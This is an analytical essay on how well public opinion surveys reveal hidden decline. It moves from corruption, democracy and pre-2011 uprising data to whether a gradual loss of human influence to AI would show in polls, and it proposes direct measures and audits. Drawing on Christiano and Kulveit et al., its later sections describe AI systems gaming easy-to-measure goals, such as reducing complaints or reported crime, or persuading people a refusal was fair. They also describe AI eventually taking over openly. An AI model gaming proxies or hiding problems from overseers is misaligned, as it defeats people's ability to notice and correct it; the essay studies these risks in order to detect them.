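Corruption is harder to check than unemployment because officials conceal it. *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken, 2009) compares villagers' answers about corruption with estimates of the money missing from road projects in about 600 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel each contained, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken used this information to estimate what each road should have cost. The missing money was the amount by which the village's official spending exceeded this estimate.

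Villagers were more likely to report corruption where more money was missing, and they could distinguish corruption in the road project from corruption in the village generally. But the relationship was very weak. Where missing expenditure was 10% higher, the probability that a villager reported any corruption in the project was less than 1% higher. One villager's complaint is therefore only very slight evidence of a difference of that size.

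Olken found that villagers' answers about corruption were a weak guide to actual corruption, partly because officials adapted to what villagers could see. Villagers know what a sack of cement costs, so they can notice an inflated price, but few can tell whether a road contains the amount of gravel on the invoice. Officials therefore stole mostly by overstating quantities. The answers were also biased. People in ethnically mixed villages perceived more corruption than others, although less money was missing there.

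Villagers were unusually well placed to observe these road projects, since they lived beside the roads and many had worked on them. People judging corruption in a national ministry have much less direct evidence. The same concealment could occur wherever the people responsible for a decline can hide it in forms the public will not notice.

*Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, reports that government audits reduced the amount of money that went missing and that their benefits exceeded their cost. Encouraging villagers to take part in oversight did not significantly reduce corruption on average. The auditing agency had a reputation for corruption, so anyone who judged the audits by that reputation would have underestimated how useful they could be.

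### Public and expert views of democratic erosion

Democracy can't be measured physically, so researchers have mostly compared the public's opinion with that of experts. Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, asks both groups to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The experts' average fell from 67 after the November 2024 election to 55 in February 2025. Public ratings differ sharply by party, and so do answers about the country's direction.

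Comparing public judgments of democracy with expert ratings tests the public's accuracy only if the experts are right, and political scientists disagree about that. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that the worldwide decline in expert ratings might partly reflect experts becoming more pessimistic. They found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade in measures that require little judgment, such as how often governments lose elections. If experts read the same alarming news as everyone else, their ratings could fall without any change in institutions.

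Researchers at the Varieties of Democracy project, which produces the best-known expert ratings, replied that such indicators miss the most common kind of erosion. A government that takes over broadcasters and harasses its opponents may still hold elections, and may win them because of those actions. The researchers also reported little sign that their experts had become harsher over time. Little and Meng's objection is strongest for global averages and weaker for countries where courts have lost powers or the government has closed newspapers, because anyone can check those events.

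Because of this dispute, agreement between the public and experts is hard to interpret. Both groups may be right, or they may have learned the same thing from the same source. Disagreement is no easier to interpret, since experts know more about institutions but may also share political views that ordinary citizens do not hold.

### Life ratings before the uprisings of 2011

In Egypt and Tunisia, personal judgments showed warning signs that economic statistics did not. Gallup classifies people as "thriving" if they rate their present life at rung 7 or higher on Cantril's ladder and expect to be at rung 8 or higher in five years. The share of people who were thriving fell in both countries while their economies grew.

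| | Earlier | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptians thriving | 29% (2005) | 12% |
| Egypt's output per head | $4,762 (2005) | $6,367 |
| Egyptians calling the economy good | 53% (2007) | 20% |
| Tunisians thriving | 24% (2008) | 14% |
| Tunisia's output per head | $8,891 (2008) | $9,489 |

The output figures for Egypt come from USSEE's *Growth of GDP and Discontent in Egypt and Tunisia*, and those for Tunisia from HuffPost's *Egyptian, Tunisian Well-Being Dropped As GDP Rose*. Some accounts give the Egyptian share for 2010 as 11%, which Gallup later corrected to 12%. Gallup notes that international institutions were meanwhile praising Tunisia's economy, and that the country rose from 40th to 32nd in the World Economic Forum's competitiveness ranking.

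Societal judgments also worsened before the revolutions, however. In Pew's surveys, the share of Egyptians who called the national economy good fell by 33 points in three years, compared with a 17-point fall in the thriving share over five. Relative to where they started, both fell by about 60%. Pew also found a steep fall in satisfaction with the country's direction. In Tunisia, people's views of public services, corruption and job prospects all worsened in the year before the revolution, according to The National's *Pre-revolution Tunisians were growing gloomier, poll shows*. These surveys suggest that the economic statistics were out of line with both personal and societal judgments, and that the optimism gap did not widen.

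Personal ratings may still have an advantage under an authoritarian government, where fear of the police can keep people from criticising the country to an interviewer. The Egyptian results suggest that fear did not stop most people from doing so, but it may have hidden part of the discontent.

These cases provide little evidence about false alarms, because Gallup drew attention to the falls in February 2011, after Tunisia's president had fled and while Egyptians were protesting. Researchers would need to know how many other countries had falling life ratings and growing economies but no uprising. In its late 2010 survey, Gallup found similarly low shares of people thriving in Egypt (9%), Yemen (11%) and the Palestinian Territories (13%). Yemen had an uprising in 2011, but the Palestinian Territories had nothing on that scale. Americans' expectations for their own lives also fell to a record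 low in 2025 while output grew, and no revolution followed.

### Discontent and votes for extreme parties

Societal judgments can have political effects even when they are false. The psychologists Anne Marthe van der Bles and Tom Postmes, working in the Netherlands, study the Zeitgeist, including the gloom about society that people can share while their own lives are going well. *The Consequences of Collective Discontent* reports that a measure of this discontent predicted votes for extreme parties on the left and right.

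Societal judgments help to forecast votes for extreme parties, but a poll can predict elections well and still be useless as a measure of national decline. A Dutch voter who wrongly believes that crime is rising may vote for an extreme party just as readily as one who believes it correctly.

Van der Bles's doctoral research, summarised in the University of Groningen's *An overview of social discontent in the Netherlands* (2017), found that discontented people interpret headlines and news reports differently from other people, and that discontent is related to the media people use. If discontented people read ambiguous news as bad news, their pessimism could persist after conditions improve.

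Rooduijn and van der Brug argue in *It's not just Trump* that populist politicians make their own supporters more discontented, which wins them more support. If so, part of the correlation between gloom and extreme votes comes from parties making their voters gloomier. Personal judgments may matter too, since far-right supporters in Europe also tend to be pessimistic about their own futures.

### Where societal judgments do better than personal ones

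The studies use methods too different to support a single estimate of how informative societal judgments are. Grouping the studies by what the researchers tried to predict makes the results clearer.

| What researchers tried to predict | Societal judgments | Personal judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential approval, 1954–1988 | Accounted for 58% of the variance | Accounted for 15% |
| US recessions since 1978 | Warned of five out of six; false alarm in 2021–22 | No separate test |
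| Missing money in Indonesian roads | Very weak relationship | No equivalent |
| Uprisings in Egypt and Tunisia | Fell sharply beforehand | Fell sharply beforehand |
| Votes for extreme parties | Predicted them | High well-being did not rule out shared discontent |

Societal judgments have their clearest advantage over personal ones in predicting political opinions and behaviour. This is unsurprising, because approving of a president or voting for a party is partly a judgment of society. Even for presidential approval, the advantage was modest once researchers accounted for the previous quarter's approval.

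Personal judgments describe present conditions better than judgments of the country do. In the Michigan data, when unemployment rose by one point over a quarter, people's reports of their own finances fell by about 6 points on a 200-point scale, but their five-year expectations for the country showed no detectable change. Expectations for the country are more informative about the future, though professional forecasts may already contain much of that information.

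For recessions, the fairest comparison would be between the question about family finances and the questions about the country, counting false alarms as well as successes for each. The University of Michigan's consumer survey has included both kinds of question long enough to make this possible. Forecasters usually combine the answers into one index, which doesn't show which kind signaled a recession.

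Most of the events in these studies also happened within about two years of the survey. Recessions, elections and uprisings have dates, so researchers can tell whether a warning came first. None of these studies tests whether the public notices institutions weakening over 20 or 30 years, a decline that has no specific date.

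## Whether a gradual loss of human influence to AI would show in public judgments

A gradual loss of human influence to AI systems might have no clear date, unlike a recession or an election. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019), imagines people giving AI systems goals that are easy to measure, such as raising a company's profits or reducing the number of reported crimes. The systems pursue these goals very well, and over time the goals diverge from what people wanted. For example, a police force could reduce complaints by preventing crime, but also by discouraging complaints and giving people a false sense of security. People notice and correct such problems until the systems become too complex for human reasoning to correct.

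Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Many ordinary people would have "a vague sense that something has gone wrong" and might push for reform without a clear aim. Intellectuals would disagree about whether the situation was good or bad, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a similar process that doesn't require any AI system to seek power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, competition pushes companies and governments to use them, and the need for people shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result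 to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and can be less responsive to them.

### Why life at home could stay comfortable

People could lose most of their influence over the economy and still become richer. Suppose they earn 60 of every 100 units that an economy produces, which is about labour's share of American output over the past century. Output then quadruples to 400, but AI systems do most of the work and people's share falls to 20%. People now receive 80 units instead of 60, so on average they are a third richer, though a much smaller part of the economy depends on their earnings. If a pollster asked about their finances, most would correctly say they had improved.

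Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as distinct from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In their simplified model, wages grow as automation begins and collapse before it is complete. In that case, people's ratings of their own finances would improve for much of the period and fall only late in it.

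People's judgments of their own lives would reflect some of the loss, since people notice losing their jobs even if a government payment replaces the wage. But they learn little from private life about who decides how companies invest, what goes into a law or whom the police watch. An AI system could also raise people's *reported* life satisfaction, one of Christiano's examples of a goal that is easy to measure, without helping anyone live a better life.

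Judgments of society could improve too. Kulveit and colleagues think a state run largely by AI systems might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, while elections continued but decided less. People who judge the country's direction by crime and services would then say it was going well. The standard question about the country's direction could therefore miss a loss of human influence, because it does not separate how well society works from who controls it.

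### What a vague unease can confirm

Widespread pessimism about society can look like a fulfilled prediction to someone who takes the scenario seriously. Christiano expected the public to sense a problem without being able to say what it is, and in polls across many countries, many people say society is going the wrong way.

A sceptic can reply that pollsters found people with this unease long before anyone used a chatbot. Americans have reported moral decline at about the same rate since 1949, and more of them have been dissatisfied than satisfied with the country for over twenty years. Christiano's wording partly supports this objection. He writes that many people "already" have this vague sense, and if he meant 2019 rather than the future he imagines, the unease came before the loss of influence it would signal.

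If most people in a country are usually uneasy about its direction, their unease is only weak evidence that AI systems are taking over human influence. Suppose most people are uneasy in 95% of the years in which this is happening and in 90% of the years in which it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises a prior probability of 10% to about 10.5%. In a year when most people were not uneasy, the ratio would be 0.05 ÷ 0.10, or 0.5, and the probability would fall to about 5%, but such years would be rare in a country that is usually gloomy.

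More signs of the same kind would add little evidence. Christiano's story also includes rising wealth, disagreement among intellectuals and badly aimed populist movements, all of which are common in ordinary times. If six such signs were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.05, together they would raise a probability of 10% to only 13%. They are probably not independent, since gloom encourages populism, so the combined effect would be smaller.

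The scenario predicts a comfortable, growing and vaguely worried society, which is what many people see around them anyway, so the public mood is poor evidence for it. The scenario can still be falsified, because it also includes events that would be very odd in ordinary times. Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of output falling gradually towards zero. If AI systems became able to do nearly all jobs and labour's share stayed at 60% for decades, their account of the economy would be wrong.

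Christiano's police example can also be tested. If police forces were hiding crime rather than preventing it, recorded crime would fall while surveys of victims showed no improvement. In the United States in 2025, both recorded violent crime and the victimization survey's rate of serious violence fell, so there was no sign of such hiding.

The sceptic's point that people have always complained removes a reason to think the scenario more likely, but does not make it less likely. Someone who puts its probability at 40% because they find the economic argument convincing can accept everything the sceptic says about opinion polls and stay at 40%.

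Gloom would be more informative in countries where it is unusual. Fewer than half of the Malaysians and Singaporeans in the Ipsos survey called 2025 a bad year for their country. If most people there became gloomy and stayed that way for several years without a recession or political crisis, that would be better evidence of a real change than another year of gloom in France.

The speed of the change also matters. In a discussion under the essay, Christiano wrote that the period in which people can no longer steer society might look quite brief to an onlooker, perhaps lasting roughly a year before AI systems took over openly. In the same discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that this stage would be stable at all. He thought people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to undo the damage, and people who could no longer do so would soon lose almost all control.

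Slow and fast changes are both hard to detect in polls. A drift of 0.3 points a year takes about two decades of annual surveys to stand out from noise of 4 points. A change that lasts only five years gives five annual readings, so the gloomy share would have to rise by about 2.5 points a year for the trend to reach two standard errors. Monthly polls would help, but less than the same number of independent readings would, because results from neighbouring months are correlated.

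### Whether people would resist

People might react with more than vague unease. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for treating the public as nearly passive onlookers. He argues that they extend current technical and economic trends but leave out how people interpret a new technology, form movements for and against it, and sometimes fight over it. He also objects that the feedback in these scenarios always makes things worse, although public opposition could slow the process.

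Jedlička supports this with history. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI, and a few activists have gone on hunger strike against the development of more powerful systems. Jedlička expects people whose jobs depend on AI companies to form one political bloc and people who lose work or autonomy to form another. He adds that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did.

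If Jedlička is right, pollsters should expect specific anger at AI companies and the governments that support them, rather than a general feeling that the country is in decline. Such anger would be easier to tell apart from the usual pessimism about society. But he also argues that people respond to their interpretation of events, so they may blame AI for layoffs caused by a bad business decision. Protests against AI would then occur whether or not people were losing influence, though perhaps more often when they were.

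Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that even if people notice the loss of influence, they may fail to stop it, because a country that refuses to use AI falls behind its rivals and because AI could make it easier for a state to prevent protests. Christiano also expects that some states would try to slow down and would lose economic and military power by doing so. The Luddites fit this view at least as well as they fit Jedlička's, since they noticed what was happening to their trade and lost anyway. History better supports the claim that people would notice than the claim that noticing would be enough to stop the loss.

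Resistance could also make a correct warning look false. Suppose people protest early, governments respond by requiring human officials to make important decisions, and the loss of influence never happens. A researcher who later compares the protests with what followed counts them as a false alarm. To avoid this mistake, the researcher would have to find out whether the protests changed any policies.

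Jedlička argues that countries will probably adopt AI at different speeds because their laws, labour markets and political systems differ. Researchers could then compare countries that have handed many decisions to AI systems with otherwise similar countries that have not. If complaints grew only in the first group, worldwide trends in news or social media could not explain the difference.

### What people expect AI to do to them and to society

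For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, the polling company YouGov asked about 2,000 people online in each of six countries whether generative AI would make their own life better or worse, and whether it would make society better or worse. Both questions had the same answer options. The last column of the table shows the balance of "better" over "worse" for people's own lives minus the same balance for society.

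| June–July 2025 | Own life better | Own life worse | Society better | Society worse | Gap in balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 24% | 30% | 20% | 49% | 23 |
| United States | 33% | 25% | 30% | 42% | 20 |
| France | 24% | 25% | 20% | 41% | 20 |
| Argentina | 49% | 11% | 46% | 25% | 17 |
| Denmark | 31% | 17% | 36% | 25% | 3 |
| Japan | 37% | 10% | 42% | 13% | −2 |
| Average | 33% | 19% | 32% | 33% | 15 |

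In four countries, more people expected AI to improve their own lives than to worsen them, and in three, clearly more expected it to worsen society than to improve it. Almost as many people expected AI to improve society (32%) as their own lives (33%), so the gap comes almost entirely from more people expecting it to worsen society than their own lives. On average, 39% expected AI to make their own lives neither better nor worse, compared with 27% for society. Many people seem to expect AI to harm others but not affect their own lives.

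People can reasonably be optimistic about their own lives and pessimistic about society if the harm falls on a minority of households. Comfortable households would make roughly the same judgments under the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so the gap does little to distinguish that scenario from ordinary concern about other people.

Denmark and Japan are exceptions. In both countries, more people expected AI to improve society than expected it to improve their own lives. Ipsos also found the usual optimism gap in Japan when it asked about the past year, so the Japanese result seems to be about AI rather than how people there generally answer such questions.

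Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Americans expecting AI to make society better fell by 6 points and the share expecting it to make society worse rose by 7, which moved the balance from about even to 12 points negative. The Reuters Institute reports that weekly use of AI tools rose only from 31% to 36% over the same period, so greater personal experience is unlikely to explain a swing that large.

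The survey also asked how AI would affect people's dealings with twelve kinds of organisation and group. On average, optimists outnumbered pessimists by 26 points for search engines, 22 for scientists and 18 for healthcare. Pessimists outnumbered optimists only for the news media (by 3 points), national governments (6), and politicians and political parties (13). People's views therefore depend on where AI is used, and they are most worried about its use in politics, one of the areas where Kulveit and colleagues expect human influence to disappear. The worry may have little to do with AI, though, because many people already distrusted politicians. Asking about the same politicians without AI would help to separate worry about AI from distrust of politicians.

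In the Ipsos survey of 30 countries in autumn 2025, 67% thought it likely that AI would lead to many job losses in their country in 2026, up from 64% a year earlier, while 43% thought it would create many new jobs. Ipsos did not ask whether respondents expected to lose their own jobs, so these figures cannot show an optimism gap about AI and work. The closest personal question was about disposable income, which 47% expected to rise in 2026. At least 14% of respondents must therefore have thought many job losses likely in their country while expecting their own disposable income to rise.

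Americans are more pessimistic than experts about AI's long-run effect on jobs. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation from a Stanford University institute, 64% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years and 5% expect it to increase them. Among experts, the shares are 39% and 19%. Businesses report a small effect so far, with a worldwide survey by the data company S&P Global putting AI's net effect on employment at −5 points over the past year and forecasting −2 for 2026. The public therefore seems right about the direction of the change, but whether job losses count as "many" depends on the respondent.

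Fear of job losses is also a poor guide to fear of losing control. In the Ipsos survey, Indonesia and Singapore had the highest shares of people expecting many job losses, at 76% each. Stanford HAI reports that both were also among the countries with the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI responsibly, at 76% and 81% respectively. Trust was lowest in the United States, at 31%, against an average of 54%. People in Indonesia and Singapore seem to expect their governments to manage the disruption.

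Private use of AI keeps growing. In a survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) found that more than half of respondents in 20 of 21 countries had used an AI application in the past year. Respondents were uncertain about work but preferred advances through AI to protecting the industries it affects. People who think AI is risky for society may still have good reason to use it themselves. Kulveit and colleagues expect such individually sensible choices to drive the gradual loss of human influence.

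These questions are all about whether AI will make things better or worse, not whether people have a say. Someone could rightly answer "better" while losing influence. A question aimed at that loss would be about who makes decisions and whether anyone can change them.

### Being unable to overrule a decision

One possible sign of lost influence is a complaint that many people could make from their own experience: an organisation made a decision about them, such as refusing a loan, cancelling a benefit or rejecting a job application, and they could not find a person with the power to change it. This complaint is more clearly connected to influence than a general feeling that the country is in decline. People's answers would also depend less on their all following the same news, because they would be reporting something that happened to them.

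A survey could ask people who wanted an organisation to reconsider a decision in the past year whether they reached a human being, and whether that person could change the outcome. Suppose that 150 of 200 such people reached someone, and 90 of those 150 spoke to someone who could change the outcome. The success rate would be 75% if the survey asked only the first question, but 45% if it asked both. The second question matters because a company could keep friendly staff on its telephone lines after taking away their power to overrule the system.

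Asking whether AI made the decision would work less well, because people often do not know. When the Reuters Institute asked people whether they had seen an AI-generated answer to an online search in the past week, 19% could not say. People will know even less about how a bank assessed their application than about what appeared on their own screens.

Complaints about unresponsive organisations can also arise without any loss of human influence to AI. Large organisations ignored people before they used AI, and a company can cut its customer service staff simply to save money. The share of people reporting such experiences would therefore need a baseline from before organisations widely adopted AI, and that period is already ending. Surveys could still compare organisations that have automated their decisions with those that have not.

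People could also lose influence without making the complaint. An AI system might handle appeals quickly, politely and fairly, and satisfy nearly everyone, while other AI systems wrote the rules it applied. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI advice about which laws to pass and how to write them. A citizen who successfully appealed a parking fine would not notice that. The complaint is therefore much more informative about individual decisions than about policy.

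Christiano's essay suggests that organisations judged by their number of complaints have a reason to use AI to reduce complaints, whether or not the service improves. Independent surveys are harder to manipulate than an organisation's own records, just as surveys of victims are harder to manipulate than police records, but AI systems could still affect the answers by persuading people that a refusal was fair. In the same discussion with Shulman, Christiano said that recognising the underlying problem might require facts too complicated for people to understand. People cannot complain about a problem they don't recognise, even if a survey question is well worded.

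Insiders might notice a loss of influence earlier than the public. Judges, civil servants and managers know how often they depart from an AI system's recommendation and whether they could explain a decision without it. Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order and find that nobody carries it out. Less dramatic cases would come first, such as a benefits officer who has formal authority over a case but no time to examine it. Officials who report this are admitting that they don't do part of their job, so their reports are more credible than complaints about a rival department.

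### Measuring influence directly

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly instead of inferring it from public opinion, with separate measures for the economy, culture and the state. The table compares some of their measures with what an ordinary survey respondent might be able to report.

| Area | Direct measures | What people could report |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's and AI's shares of output; share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; AI spending that nobody supervises | Changes in their own pay and work |
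| Culture | Share of widely consumed content that people mainly created; how common and deep relationships with AI are | How often they turn to AI for company |
| State | Complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policy and security; whether voting still changes outcomes | Whether an official could reconsider their case |

Some of these figures already exist. Statistical agencies publish labour's share of output, and the Reuters Institute found that 7% of people in the six countries it surveyed used AI for social interaction weekly in 2025, including 13% of those aged 18 to 24. Measuring others, such as AI's share of output separate from labour and capital, would first require deciding what to count.

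A slow change would show up sooner in labour's share of income than in polls. If labour's share varied by 1 point a year for ordinary reasons and AI lowered it by 0.3 points a year, the trend would reach two standard errors after nine annual figures. An opinion poll with the same drift and 4 points of noise would need about 21. But labour's share can also fall because of trade or the growing power of large companies, and it could stay high while most people lost out if a few highly paid employees of AI companies earned most of the wages.

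The share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems is more closely tied to the loss of human influence, but it is much harder to measure. A company's managers might make 100 important decisions in a year, with an AI system ranking the options each time, and choose the top-ranked option in 97 cases. Officially, people would have made every decision. The count of 97 would be the same whether the managers had checked the rankings carefully and found them good or had stopped thinking about them.

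An experiment could distinguish managers who still use their own judgment from those who leave the choice to the ranking and mostly approve whatever comes first. In a sample of less important decisions, researchers could secretly swap the first and third options. Managers using their own judgment would often still choose the better option. This test would show more than asking managers whether they felt in control, because people who have stopped checking may sincerely believe that they are still deciding.

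Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people. They may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. On the paper's definition, the loss is permanent only when no realistic way of restoring human influence remains, which could happen even if people were prosperous.

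Direct measures of human influence should include how easily organisations can take work back from AI. A hospital could test once a year how long its staff would need to resume running admissions without AI. A government could count its successful and failed attempts to take functions back from AI systems. A company where AI makes 80% of decisions but people could resume them within a week might be in a better position than one where AI makes 40% and no remaining employee knows how to do the work.

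Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of these systems have no outside reference point for judging how well they serve people. They also leave open how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and at what point the loss of influence becomes critical. For example, a measured rise from 20% to 30% in the share of corporate decisions made by AI would not show that people had lost anything they wanted to keep.

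Direct measures still have an advantage over general opinion, much as engineers' samples revealed more about corruption in the Indonesian road projects than villagers' impressions did. But they can be manipulated. A company that must report its automated decisions could have a manager sign each one and report it as a human decision. Auditors would need access to the company's records and, as AI systems grow more complex, perhaps AI tools of their own. Kulveit and colleagues warn that human review of AI decisions may come to depend on more AI.

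Answers to general opinion questions may become less useful as people get more of their information from AI systems. The Reuters Institute found that the share of people using AI tools to get news each week doubled from 3% to 6% between 2024 and 2025, and that 54% had seen an AI-generated search answer in the previous week. Newspapers tend to emphasise bad news, at least about the economy, whereas AI systems that companies train to please their users might be more reassuring.

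Public gloom could become rarer as people lost influence to AI. Suppose that 65% of the public is gloomy in ordinary times, but only 50% is gloomy once AI systems make most decisions and supply most of the news. One person's gloom would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.50 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.77, and would be slight evidence against a loss of influence. This is only a possibility, but it means that a future fall in pessimism would not be reassuring by itself. Interpreting it would require independent records of who makes decisions and whether people can reverse them.
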